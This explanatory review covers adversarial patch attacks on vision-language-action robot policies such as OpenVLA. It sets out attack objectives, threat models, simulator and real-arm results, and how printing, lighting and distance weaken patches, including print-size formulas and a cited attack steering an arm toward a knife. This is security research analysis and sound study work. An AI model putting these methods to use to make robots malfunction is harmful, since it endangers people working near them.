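# How adversarial patches developed in simulation fare when printed and shown to real robot arms

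## Robot policies, adversarial patches and how attacks on them are measured

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Engineers usually build one by further training a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web, on recordings of robots at work. Roboticists call any such controller a policy.

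An adversarial patch is a small region of an image with pixels optimised to make a neural network err. Such patches were first used to fool image classifiers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, were among the first to make them for vision-language-action models (VLAs), where a wrong output can make a robot arm move incorrectly. In a simulator, their best patches made the robot fail every task. Far fewer experiments have tested printed patches in front of a camera that guides a real arm.

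### From a camera image to a movement

Much of this research attacks or starts from OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, each divide a camera image of 224 by 224 pixels into small tiles and turn every tile into a list of numbers. DINOv2 contributes mostly spatial detail and SigLIP mostly meaning, and the model joins their two lists for each tile. A small two-layer network, the projector, converts the joined lists into the form in which a language model receives words. The language model, Llama 2, processes them together with the instruction and outputs seven tokens in sequence. Three encode a change in the position of the robot's hand, three encode a change in its rotation, and the last opens or closes the gripper.

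OpenVLA's developers took the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2, which normally stand for pieces of text, and made them stand for movement values. For each of the seven numbers that specify a movement, they divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. Wang and colleagues put the width of a bin at about 0.007, so an attack that only shifts an output to the neighbouring bin barely alters the movement, whereas an image classifier is wrong as soon as its top answer changes. To be useful, a patch has to shift the numbers a long way or keep shifting them.

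After each command, the camera supplies a new image and OpenVLA computes the next command, about six times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains that OpenVLA receives only the current image, with no history. A patch that stays in view is therefore in the input at every step, and the model has no earlier, clean image to compare it with. Errors also accumulate, because each command starts from wherever the last one left the arm.

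Five other policies recur as victims:

- OpenVLA-OFT has the same backbone as OpenVLA and a new action head, the part that produces the movements. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, replaced the tokens with continuous numbers and had the model output eight steps of movement in one pass.
- UniVLA also starts from Prismatic-7B, the public vision-language model behind OpenVLA. In the design that Bu, Yang and colleagues (2025) present in *UniVLA*, it predicts four abstract action tokens, which a small decoder translates into commands for a particular robot.
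- π0 combines PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with three billion parameters, with a smaller "action expert". Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, trained the expert by flow matching: it starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a sequence of 50 actions.
- π0-FAST keeps the PaliGemma backbone but returns to tokens. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, compress each second of movement much as JPEG compresses a picture, and the model outputs the compressed tokens one by one.
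- π0.5 builds on π0 and again starts from a web-trained vision-language model. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, used FAST tokens for the first stage of training and a flow-matching action expert to generate movements at run time.

Both a policy's ancestry and its action head matter to an attacker. OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA descend from one public model, while π0 and π0-FAST descend from another. Their action heads also differ. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) explains that token-based policies add movements to the model's vocabulary, while flow-based policies generate them directly from noise. π0 is flow-based, so it has no action-token probabilities for an attack to shift.

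### What a patch attack computes

In the digital version of the attack, software pastes the patch into each camera image before the policy receives it. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, give the operation in a form equivalent to this:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · T(patch)

Here x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. T is a geometric transformation that positions, skews and rotates the patch. M is a mask the size of the image, with ones where the transformed patch lies and zeros elsewhere, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The first term blanks out the patch's area and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, and the second fills that area with the patch. Attackers also limit the patch's area. Lu and colleagues use 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image.

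The attacker then looks for the patch that does the most damage on average:

best patch = the patch that maximises E[ J(π, x′) ], averaged over x and T

π is the policy and J is a score for how far its output has gone wrong. E stands for the average, taken over many images x from the robot's tasks and many random transformations T. The choice of J decides what sort of failure the attacker gets. One of the scores that Wang and colleagues devised rewards pushing each movement number towards whichever end of its range lies furthest from the correct value. Another rewards turning the hand away from its proper direction of travel. A third is targeted, and rewards one particular movement that the attacker has picked in advance, such as no movement at all.

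The search begins with random pixels. The software pastes them in under a random transformation, runs the policy, and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to improve J. It adjusts the patch a little and repeats. Wang and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds, each with 50 smaller steps.

Averaging over T is called expectation over transformation, a technique that Wang and colleagues take from 2018 work by Anish Athalye and others. Without it, the search could produce a pattern that works at only one angle. But the technique prepares a patch only for the changes in T. In Wang and colleagues' training, T contained only rotation and shear (evidently up to 30 degrees and 0.2, although the paper lists the two values in the opposite order), not changes in ink, lighting or camera blur.

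Their simulated tests were even less demanding. They pasted the patch unrotated at one fixed point for each group of tasks, chosen so that the patch hid neither the objects nor the robot. The formula also doesn't account for the arm passing in front of the patch. A real arm would hide part of a printed patch, but the pasted patch overwrites the arm. Many robots also have a second camera, and a real patch has to look right from both. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) addresses this by compositing the patch into two camera views in a physically consistent way.

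### What the attacker has access to

The gradient in that search comes from a model's weights, so it matters a great deal which model's weights the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the victim's own model. This is realistic for the published version of OpenVLA, which anyone can download, but less realistic for a private version that a company has fine-tuned on its own robots.

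An attacker without the victim's weights can optimise the patch on a surrogate, which is another policy they have access to, and hope that it transfers to the victim. Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who has gradients from a single surrogate and knows nothing about the victim's weights, fine-tuning data or training settings.

An attacker without access to any robot policy may still have the public model from which the victim policy was trained, such as Prismatic-7B or PaliGemma. But training changes the parts the two models share, which weakens this approach. OpenVLA's developers found it crucial to keep training the image encoders on robot data, so the victim's encoders no longer exactly match the public copies. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that suits such an attacker because it ignores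 the action head and disrupts only the internal representations of image and text. It requires no prior knowledge of the policy's architecture or the robot, but the attacker still needs some encoder to run.

The most restricted attacker cannot see the policy's weights and can only query it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) defines this attacker as one who submits images and instructions to the policy and observes only the predicted actions. Without a gradient, the attacker has to infer from those actions which changes to the patch help. As in the white-box version of this threat model, the attacker may place one patch in the robot's view but cannot alter the weights, the training data, the robot's state or the instruction.

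An attacker may also have limited knowledge of the scene. Many attacks assume that the attacker can study complete recordings of a task beforehand. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker observe only a short first stretch of the task, after which the patch cannot change. This is a different team from the 2024 one, despite the shared surnames.

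### Benchmarks, failure rates and controls

Most of the published numbers come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a Franka Emika Panda arm handles household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks, and Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 500 demonstrations for each suite. The Spatial suite varies the layout, the Object suite varies the objects, the Goal suite varies the aim of the task, and the Long suite contains tasks with several steps. Researchers commonly test a separately fine-tuned copy of OpenVLA on each suite, which makes it harder to distinguish white-box attacks from transfer attacks. For example, Wang and colleagues (2024) optimised a patch on the Long copy and tested it on all four, but only the Long result was white-box in the strict sense.

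BridgeData V2 contains 60,096 trajectories recorded on real robots in 24 environments, covering 13 skills such as grasping and placing. An attacker can paste a patch into these recordings and compute what the policy would do next. Because the recorded arm does not react to the new command, the data can be used to train a patch but not to determine whether the robot would have completed the task. Researchers use a simulator for that.

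The task failure rate is the share of attempts in which the robot does not complete its task, or 100% minus the success rate. Sample sizes vary: Wang and colleagues ran each task 50 times, or 500 attempts per suite, while Lu and colleagues ran each task ten times, or 100 per suite. The rate also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Wang and colleagues stop an attempt at a time limit, so an arm that hesitates until time runs out counts the same as one that swings wildly. They therefore also report how far the movement numbers deviate, as a share of the largest possible error. A patch can cause total failure without extreme movements. One of theirs produced a 100% failure rate in LIBERO with an average deviation of only 17.9% of the maximum on the three position numbers.

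A failure rate under attack means little unless it is compared with the robot's failure rates with no patch and with a control patch. The control is an unoptimised patch of the same size, such as noise, plain grey or an ordinary picture, and it measures the effect of merely covering part of the view. With no patch, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of LIBERO attempts on average and 46.3% in the Long suite. With a patch of random noise, the average rose to 28.3% and the rate in the Spatial suite rose from 15.3% to 28.8%, so covering a corner of the image can do harm by itself. The optimised pattern therefore accounts for roughly 72 percentage points of a 100% failure rate in these experiments.

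Not every study includes a noise patch as a control. In their transfer tests against OpenVLA-OFT, Lu and colleagues report results only for the unpatched robot and several competing attacks. The weakest of those attacks is a rough substitute for the control. Against the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites, one older patch raised the failure rate only from 1.75% to 8.75%, so covering that much of the view probably has little effect on this policy.

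### Results labelled "physical" that involve no physical robot

Several papers divide their results into "simulated" and "physical" columns, but both columns report tests in simulation, with no printed patches or real arms. Wang and colleagues use "physical" for patches that they optimised on BridgeData V2 with the original OpenVLA and then pasted into LIBERO, as they did with the others. "Patch trained on real video" is a more accurate name. The table gives these patches' average failure rates across the four LIBERO suites, all measured in the simulator.

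| Patch pasted into LIBERO | Trained on simulated data | Trained on real video ("physical") |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise (control, untrained) | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Turns the hand off its course | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Targeted: no change of position | 100% | 86.6% |
| Pushes position numbers to their extremes | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows show that the label is misleading. They are identical in both columns because they come from the same simulated runs, and real robots would have been very unlikely to match the simulator's failure rates to a decimal place.

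The right-hand column is useful because it measures whether a patch still works when both the model and the imagery change. But the change is from real recordings to a simulator, and someone who designs a patch in simulation and prints it needs results for a change from simulation to the real world.

Lu and colleagues use the same labels, which can easily mislead. Against OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites, their patch caused a failure rate of 94.25% in the "simulated" column and 59.75% in the "physical" one. They attribute the harder physical transfer partly to cluttered, blurry training video, which is plausible. They also suggest that smoothing and mechanical redundancy in a real robot absorb some of the errors, but this cannot explain the gap between the columns because both sets of results come from the LIBERO simulator.

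Printed-patch trials, in which a real camera films the patch and its images guide a real arm, are separate and much smaller experiments. Lu and colleagues describe theirs in a short appendix, with three tasks and three repetitions. Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials, and the patch that had made the robot fail every time in LIBERO made it fail in about 43% of them.

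## The first printed-patch test on a real arm

Wang and colleagues released their study in November 2024 and presented a revised version at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference, in October 2025. The study seems to contain the first test of an adversarial patch on a real arm controlled by a VLA. The physical test takes up only one paragraph in the paper and another in the supplement, and nearly all the other results come from simulators.

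### Three objectives

The team devised three attacks that use the search procedure from the previous section but score patches differently. Each score is a loss, so a lower value means a more harmful patch.

The untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) pushes each movement number towards the end of its range that lies farthest from the correct value. If the correct value is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, the target is −1, which is 1.2 away, and not 1, which is only 0.8 away. The software then minimises

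UADA loss = E[ Σᵢ (softᵢ − farᵢ)² ]

Here i runs over the movement numbers under attack, and farᵢ is the farther end of the range for number i. The term softᵢ is the average of the 256 bin values, weighted by the probabilities the policy assigns them.

The loss uses the weighted average because the policy acts only on its most probable bin, and a small change to the patch usually leaves that bin the same. Suppose a patch moves 10% of the probability from 0.2 to −1. The robot still moves by 0.2, but the weighted average drops to 0.08 and the loss falls from 1.44 to 1.17. The falling loss can therefore guide the search long before the robot's behaviour changes.

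The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) considers only the three position numbers, which together form an arrow in space. It minimises

UPA loss = E[ α · cos(m′, m) + β / ‖m′ − m‖ ]

where m is the correct movement and m′ is the movement with the patch in view. The cosine is 1 when the two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The second term is very large while m′ is still close to m and shrinks quickly as they separate, so it gets the search moving and then leaves direction to dominate. After trying four combinations, the team settled on α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

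The targeted manipulation attack (TMA) forces a movement that the attacker has chosen:

TMA loss = E[ −Σᵢ log pᵢ(target) ]

The term pᵢ(target) is the probability that the policy assigns to the chosen bin for number i. The loss is the standard one for training a classifier, with the attacker's value in place of the correct value. The target was zero in the main experiments.

### Why one bin hardly matters

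The team also built a baseline, the untargeted manipulation attack (UMA), from an ordinary attack on image classifiers. UMA only lowers the probability of the correct bin. Its loss therefore improves just as much when the prediction shifts to the neighbouring bin as when it shifts to the far end of the range, even though these outcomes are very different for a robot.

The bin width of about 0.007 (nearer 0.0078, if 256 bins run from −1 to 1) is in normalized units, which users have to convert with statistics for their robot and dataset, according to OpenVLA's model card. On a robot whose usual steps span 5 cm, one bin would be about 0.2 mm, far too little to make a gripper miss a carrot.

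One-bin errors don't add up to much either. Repeated for 100 consecutive steps, they total 0.78, less than one full-sized step, and the policy can steer back because it gets a new image after every step. In the November 2024 version, Wang and colleagues contrasted a shift of 0.007 with one of 0.889, which is more than a hundred bins away. UADA tries to produce the larger shifts.

### Results in the simulator

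UADA patches covering 5% of the image raised OpenVLA's average failure rate in LIBERO to 100%, compared with 23.5% with no patch and 28.3% with noise. The rate reached 100% whether the patch was trained on simulated data or real video.

With patches trained on simulated data, the UMA baseline already produced average failure rates of 99.5% to 99.8%, so UADA had little room to raise them. UADA did cause larger errors, with an average deviation on the first position number of 21.0% of the maximum, against 14.1% for UMA. The failure rates differ much more when the patch is trained on real video. When attacking that same number, UMA caused 60.8% failure and UADA 98.8% in the Object suite, and 64.8% and 92.6% in the Goal suite. This gap is the better reason to prefer UADA for a physical test, because a printed patch also has to work on images unlike those it was trained on.

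UPA was less dependable. Its real-video patch caused 95.6% failure in the Spatial suite but only about 57% in the Object and Goal suites.

The TMA results show which parts of a movement a robot can lose and still complete its task. The table gives the failure rate, averaged over the four suites, when the patch tries to hold either one number or all three position numbers at zero.

| Number forced to zero | Patch trained on simulated data | Patch trained on real video |
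|---|---|---|
| Position, x | 99.5% | 68.7% |
| Position, y | 99.8% | 84.2% |
| Position, z | 99.3% | 51.0% |
| Rotation about x | 67.6% | 58.6% |
| Rotation about y | 98.2% | 68.8% |
| Rotation about z | 93.2% | 51.2% |
| Gripper | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| All three positions | 100% | 86.6% |

In the first column, the attack on rotation about the x-axis has the least effect. Wang and colleagues explain that some tasks, such as picking up a bowl, do not require the hand to turn about that axis, so the robot can finish them even if the attack works as intended.

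They also tried to force the first position number to 0.5, −0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. With these targets, the patches trained on simulated data caused between 74.2% and 87.8% failure, compared with 99.5% for a target of zero. About a quarter of the attempts succeeded with the −1.0 target, even though an arm driven at its limit along one axis at every step could hardly complete anything. The patch must often have failed to hold its target value during those runs, so "targeted" describes the aim of the attack better than the control it achieved.

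The no-patch figures in these tables were probably taken from published results rather than from a new run of the unpatched policy. An experiment with 500 attempts can only yield multiples of 0.2%, and neither 15.3% (Spatial) nor 46.3% (Long) is one. All four suite figures also match, to the decimal, the success rates that *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists for OpenVLA. Reusing published results would barely affect a comparison between 23.5% and 100%, but it would make the effect of the noise patch, which averages under five points, less certain, because some of the difference may come from the set-up.

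*Quantile Head* also lists policies that are much more reliable than OpenVLA. Without a patch, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 fail about 3% of LIBERO attempts, and the paper's own policy fails 0.7%.

Finally, the team reports that the attack still worked against most of the four simple defences they applied to patched images, which were JPEG compression, blurring, added noise and a reduced number of colours. Each defence digitally alters an image that already contains a perfect copy of the patch, so this is a much easier test for the attack than a printout in front of a webcam.

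### The same patches on LLaRA

Wang and colleagues tested whether patches made on OpenVLA would also harm LLaRA, another vision-language policy, in a simulated benchmark called VIMA. They pasted each of eight patches, four made from simulated data and four from real video, into the top left corner of the image. VIMA has four levels of difficulty, and each average below is calculated from the eight results the team lists for that level.

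| VIMA level | No patch | Average of the eight patches | Most harmful patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 14.9% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 22.2% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 20.8% | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 66.2% | 72.4% | 76.4% |

The most harmful of the eight patches raised the failure rate by 6.3 percentage points at level 1, 15.3 at level 2, 8.4 at level 3 and 10.2 at level 4. These increases are small compared with the near-total failures in LIBERO, and they are inflated because the patch was picked after the results were known. An attacker who had to choose a patch in advance would expect an increase closer to the average, which was 5 to 10 points above the unpatched rate.

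Even those increases may not be due to the optimised pattern. The team did not test a noise patch on LLaRA, and noise alone had raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 13.5 points in one LIBERO suite. The level 2 results do suggest that the pattern mattered, because patches trained on real video averaged 25.7% failure and those trained on simulated data 18.8%, although both covered the same corner. But the difference disappears at level 3, and at level 1 the patches trained on simulated data caused slightly more failures.

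LLaRA may have been hard to disturb because it relied less on the image than OpenVLA does. The tested version's label includes the word "Oracle", which in robotics usually means that the simulator supplies some correct information directly, in this case probably the positions of objects. If so, the test provides little evidence about transfer to a policy that has only its cameras.

The objectives designed for robots had no clear advantage here. UADA produced the highest failure rate at levels 1 and 2, and the plain UMA baseline did so at levels 3 and 4. (The supplement's text credits different attacks at the first three levels, but its table is the more detailed record.)

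### The trials on the UR10e

For the physical test, Wang and colleagues used a Universal Robots UR10e arm with a Robotiq Hand-E gripper. A single fixed colour webcam with a view from the shoulder supplied the images. They ran 100 trials and tested a patch made with UADA. They report an attack success rate of more than 43% in the main text and an average task failure rate of 43% in the supplement.

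The two accounts also differ on the tasks. The main text mentions grasping, placement and manipulation. The supplement lists four instructions: move a carrot onto a plate, move corn onto a plate, drop the carrot in a bowl, and turn a pot upright.

Perhaps the first account describes types of skill and the second gives the actual commands. The paper's introduction also refers to four tasks, and 100 trials divide evenly into four sets of 25 but not into three.

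The team doesn't report failure rates by task, which matters because flipping a pot is quite unlike dropping a carrot on a plate. If each task had 25 trials and the pot task failed every time, the other three tasks would have failed in only 18 of 75 trials, or 24%. The published results don't show whether this happened.

The team also does not state the size of the printed patch, its distance from the camera, its position on the table or the lighting, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess them.

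They also do not say which version of OpenVLA controlled the arm. Elsewhere in the paper they use both the original model and the copies fine-tuned on LIBERO. According to OpenVLA's model card, the original does not work on robots or set-ups missing from its training data, and users should first collect demonstrations and fine-tune it. The card's example of a set-up that works without fine-tuning is a WidowX arm in BridgeData environments. A UR10e with its own webcam would most likely have needed fine-tuning, although the team does not mention any.

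If they did fine-tune the policy, it is unclear which weights they used to make the patch. They do not specify whether the patch came from simulated data or real video, but they write that their patches worked in the physical world without further adaptation, which suggests that they reused one from the simulated experiments. If so, the patch had to work on a different policy as well as after being printed and filmed, and the trial was not strictly white-box. That would make 43% more impressive as a transfer result, and it would mean that printing alone does not explain the fall from 100%.

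The November 2024 version of the paper used a different formula for UADA, which rewarded distance from the correct value in either direction and set no target value. With a correct value of 0.2, a search under that formula could move up to 1 and stay there, even though −1 is farther away. In March 2025 Wang and colleagues updated UADA in their public code and fixed a bug, but the 43% physical result was already in the November version. Unless they repeated the trials and got the same figure, that result came from a patch made with the older formula rather than the one in the ICCV paper.

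### What the 43% measures

The team writes that, to evaluate the attack fairly, "we only consider tasks where the VLA model operates successfully". They excluded the cases in which the policy failed, then introduced the patch. This is reasonable, because if a robot can't flip a pot without the patch, its failure with the patch isn't evidence that the patch works. But a robot that succeeded once may fail the next time even without the patch.

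Suppose, for example, that half of the starting arrangements are easy, with a 95% chance of success without a patch, and half are hard, with a 55% chance. The experimenter tries 100 arrangements and keeps the 75 or so that succeed, about 47 of them easy and 28 hard. If the experimenter then reruns those 75 with a blank sheet of paper that has no effect on the policy, about 15 will fail, and the paper will appear to have a 20% attack success rate.

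In general, if p is the chance of success for a given arrangement, the failure rate on the second run is

1 − E[p²] / E[p]

This is zero only if every arrangement that survives the selection succeeds every time. Real arms seldom come close to that. *OpenVLA* presents it as a strength that its model succeeded at least half the time on every task in a set of tests with real Franka arms, while other methods fell below that rate on some tasks. If the UR10e policy was about as reliable, some of the 43 failures would very likely have happened anyway.

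The selection lowers the raw failure rate because it removes tasks that the robot would have failed with or without a patch. The 43% could therefore understate how often a patched robot fails across all the tasks someone might give it. It exaggerates the patch's effect only if readers assume that the robot never fails without one. The paper makes this mistake easy by putting 43% beside the simulator's 100%, which includes attempts OpenVLA would have failed anyway.

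Repeating the trials without a patch would account for failures that happen anyway, but not for the effect of covering part of the view. Measuring that effect requires a control patch, and Wang and colleagues mention none for the real arm in the paper, the supplement or the project page. The size of the effect is hard to guess. In LIBERO it seems to depend on the patch's position. A noise patch near the side of the image raised the failure rate by 0.2 to 3.2 points in three suites, but by 13.5 points in the Spatial suite, where it sat nearer the middle. The content of the control patch matters too. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a clean patch with no adversarial optimisation raised OpenVLA's average failure rate in LIBERO by 16 points, to 39.5%.

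The optimised pattern might account for anywhere from roughly 18 of the 43 points to nearly all of them. It accounts for 18 if the selected cases would have failed 20% of the time on a second run and an unoptimised sheet of paper would have added another 5 points. If the policy was almost perfectly repeatable and unaffected by a piece of paper on the table, nearly all 43 points are due to the pattern. The sample of 100 trials adds further uncertainty.

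The pattern probably had some effect. If it had none, the policy would have to fail without it in about 43% of cases where it had already succeeded once, which would make it very unreliable. Wang and colleagues also saw the arm move erratically during successful attacks, as it had in the simulator, and posted videos. An unreliable policy more typically misses a grasp or stalls, but some policies also flail without any attack. *OpenVLA* describes two older ones that sometimes waved the arm about aimlessly. Wang and colleagues did not measure how far the UR10e arm strayed in each trial, so a reader cannot separate wild movements from ordinary misses.

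A better design would have required little more than robot time. When comparing policies, OpenVLA's developers started each one from the same robot and object positions. The patch test could likewise have run each arrangement with no patch, with a noise patch of the same size in the same place, and with the adversarial patch, in random order and with every trial counted. In simulation, *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) reports how far success falls relative to a random patch, which separates the effect of the pattern from the fragility of each suite. For the UR10e, the equivalent figure would be 43% minus the failure rate with a printed noise patch, but nobody has published that failure rate.

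## What printing and filming do to a patch

Printing and filming a patch changes its pattern in ways that pasting it digitally does not. The printer, the room's lighting, the lens, the sensor and the software that shrinks the camera image to 224 by 224 pixels each alter it. Most measurements of these changes come from object detectors, which mark the objects in a picture and give each a confidence score. One photograph is enough to test a detector, but a robot trial usually shows only that a task failed, not where the patch gained or lost its effect.

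In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested the same patches before and after printing. They made patches for five objects, including a car, a cup and a stop sign, and printed them on an industrial machine that costs about $35,000. Two detectors recognised the unpatched objects with an average confidence of 0.97. Digital patches lowered this to 0.66 but printed ones only to 0.90, so less than a quarter of the effect remained. The comparison included no plain sticker, so some of the remaining effect may come from covering part of the object.

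Printing doesn't always weaken a patch this much. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) printed patches about 7 cm wide on ordinary paper with a standard printer and placed them over objects on a table. The detector's confidence fell from 0.78 to 0 for a cup and from 0.67 to 0 for a bottle, but only from 0.81 to 0.51 for a potted plant. These patches overlapped their targets, unlike a patch lying elsewhere on a robot's table. The team also tested a patch that could work from a distance, but in digital tests it stopped hiding a tennis racket once the patch was about 400 pixels away.

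### Ink and paper

A file can contain any mixture of red, green and blue, but a printer can reproduce only some of them. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where people can barely notice a difference of 1. The printed colours were also about 46% less vivid on average.

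An attacker can avoid this loss by searching only among colours that the printer can make. Shrestha and colleagues optimised one patch with a printable palette and another with evenly spaced digital colours, keeping all other settings the same. They pasted both onto vehicles in simulated aerial images and repeated the comparison with three random seeds. The printable palette clearly increased the attack's success against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. The largest increase was from 65.5% to 77.5%. Against another model, which finds whatever a text prompt names, success fell from 55.3% to 43.4%.

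Limiting the palette therefore does not always weaken a patch. Optimising without a limit is riskier, because the printer may then change the patch's colours. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues describe a printable palette, so their patches probably changed colour when printed.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed the patch with printable colours, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them. The patch never hid a vehicle from the detector in the 21 pairs of photographs taken within the simulated range of altitudes. But the simulated success rate was only 12.1%, so 21 independent attempts at that rate would all fail about 7% of the time. The trial is therefore too small to show that printing weakened the patch.

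Biton and colleagues report that 99.34% of pixels differed between digital patches and their printed versions. This measure counts even the slightest change, and 78.26% of pixels differed when they photographed an unchanged scene twice, 30 seconds apart. The largest differences, which are more informative, averaged 221 on a scale of 0 to 255 after printing and 75 between photographs of the unchanged scene.

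### Lighting, exposure and white balance

A camera records each colour channel up to a maximum value. If the picture is too bright, different light colours all reach that maximum and become the same white, which erases part of the pattern. Schack and colleagues fixed their camera's exposure and varied the room's brightness. Once the image began to clip like this, the detector did as well as it did with no patch. Dimming the room had little effect, and a digital patch kept working at every brightness they tried.

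Automatic exposure usually prevents clipping across the whole image, but it can still overexpose a white sheet on a dark table. On glossy paper, a lamp's reflection can also white out part of the patch, and the bright spot shifts when the camera moves. Shrestha and colleagues included random reflections in their training, but they used their photographs to compare lighting conditions, not glossy and matte paper.

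The colour of the light also affects how well a patch works. Schack and colleagues lit their scene with a coloured lamp, and the printed patch failed under hues from roughly blue to magenta. They then trained a small neural network to find the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation settings that would best make an ordinary photograph look like one taken under the lamp. In the example they show, this digital imitation greatly overstated the patch's effect. The detector scored 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the imitation, where a lower score means a stronger patch. The network had only 28 images to learn from, so a better one might narrow the gap.

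Most cameras also adjust white balance, rescaling red, green and blue to make a scene look neutral. The correction depends on everything in view, so a large, vivid patch could alter its own recorded colours. The lamp experiment does not separate this effect from that of the light's colour.

### Angle, focus and movement

A camera beside a robot usually looks down at the table at a slant, which makes a flat sheet look shorter and its far edge narrower than its near edge. For a 22 cm sheet tilted 45 degrees and 1 m from the lens, the far edge looks about 14% narrower, or 7 pixels out of 50.

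Tests on detectors give some indication of how much tilt a patch can tolerate. The patch that Schack and colleagues designed to work from a distance still worked at tilts of up to about 40 degrees, but stopped working when they rotated it more than 20 degrees in its own plane, even though its training had included rotation. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the success rate fell from 28.9% for views within 10 degrees of vertical to 7.4% at 30 to 40 degrees, and to zero beyond 60. They had trained that patch only on views within 8 degrees of vertical, so training on a wider range of angles might have made it more tolerant.

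Blur removes fine detail. In digital tests by Schack and colleagues, a heavily blurred patch had no influence on the detector. A fixed, focused camera should not blur a patch lying on the table, however fast the arm moves, because neither the camera nor the patch is moving. A camera on the robot's wrist moves with the arm, so it can blur the patch. If its view spans 30 cm of table, it moves at 20 cm per second and it exposes each image for a fiftieth of a second, the patch smears across 4 mm, or about 3 pixels of the policy's input.

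### Shrinking to 224 by 224 pixels

A webcam may record a printed patch in great detail, but most of that detail disappears when software shrinks the image. Shrestha and colleagues give a formula for how many patch pixels end up side by side within one image pixel:

ρ = R · g / s

R is the number of pixels across the patch, s is the width of the print and g is the width of the scene that one image pixel covers. Their aerial patch had 256 pixels across 2 m, and each image pixel covered 5.6 cm, or about 7 patch pixels. Detail much finer than that blurs together.

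For a robot camera whose view covers 1 m of table, g is about 4.5 mm after shrinking. A 50-pixel patch printed 22 cm wide then has ρ = 1, so each patch pixel covers the same area as one pixel in the policy's input. But the two grids will seldom line up. If they are half a pixel apart in both directions, each input pixel averages four patch pixels, which halves the contrast of random noise and turns a one-pixel chequerboard plain grey. At twice the distance, ρ is 2 and each input pixel averages four patch pixels even when the grids line up. A sharper camera would not help, because the software discards the extra detail.

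Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, reduced this loss by grouping a patch's pixels into larger regions of flat colour during the search. They displayed the patches on a screen in front of cardboard cut-outs of people, so ink did not affect the comparison. At most distances between 2 and 9 m, the coarser patches hid the cut-outs better than an older design did, although all the patches tended to weaken with distance. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 regions were too coarse and had little effect even digitally. The team also tried the patches on detectors that had not been used to make them, but found the physical results too poor to report.

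Distance affected success much more than lighting did in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation. From nearly overhead, success fell from 69.1% below 30 m to 3.6% above 50 m, while across three times of day it ranged only from 10.8% to 17.4%. But changing simulated daylight is much milder than using a coloured lamp or overexposing the sheet.

### How large the print has to be

Lu and colleagues' standard patch is 50 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. If the camera sees 1 m of table at that depth, the print has to be about 22 cm across. For a square patch in a square view,

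print width = √(share of the image area) × width of the view

The table applies this to the four sizes they tested. The failure rates come from LIBERO, where they attacked OpenVLA-OFT with patches trained on real video.

| Share of image | Width in pixels | Print width for a 1 m view | Task failure rate in LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 39 | 17 cm | 20.25% |
| 5% | 50 | 22 cm | 38.5% |
| 7% | 59 | 26 cm | 61.0% |
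| 10% | 71 | 32 cm | 79.25% |

(The 5% row is lower than the 59.75% given earlier for OpenVLA-OFT, evidently because Lu and colleagues used a different version of the policy here.)

The print width grows in proportion to the view. A camera that sees 60 cm of table needs a 13 cm print for a 5% patch, while a wall twice as far away as the table needs a 45 cm print. The formula assumes that the paper faces the lens. From 60 degrees off perpendicular, the sheet appears half as long, so a print on the table would need to be about 22 by 45 cm. A patch mounted closer to the lens can be smaller.

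These sizes make a patch hard to hide. A 22 cm square is slightly too wide for A4 paper and a 32 cm square is too wide for A3, so an attacker would probably have to disguise the patch as something ordinary. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made theirs look like a patterned tablecloth or placemat. They tried to make a real arm pick up a knife when the user had asked for a carrot. A smooth, picture-like patch succeeded in 17 of 50 trials and a noisier-looking one in 19 of 50, so the better disguise lowered the success rate only slightly, if at all.

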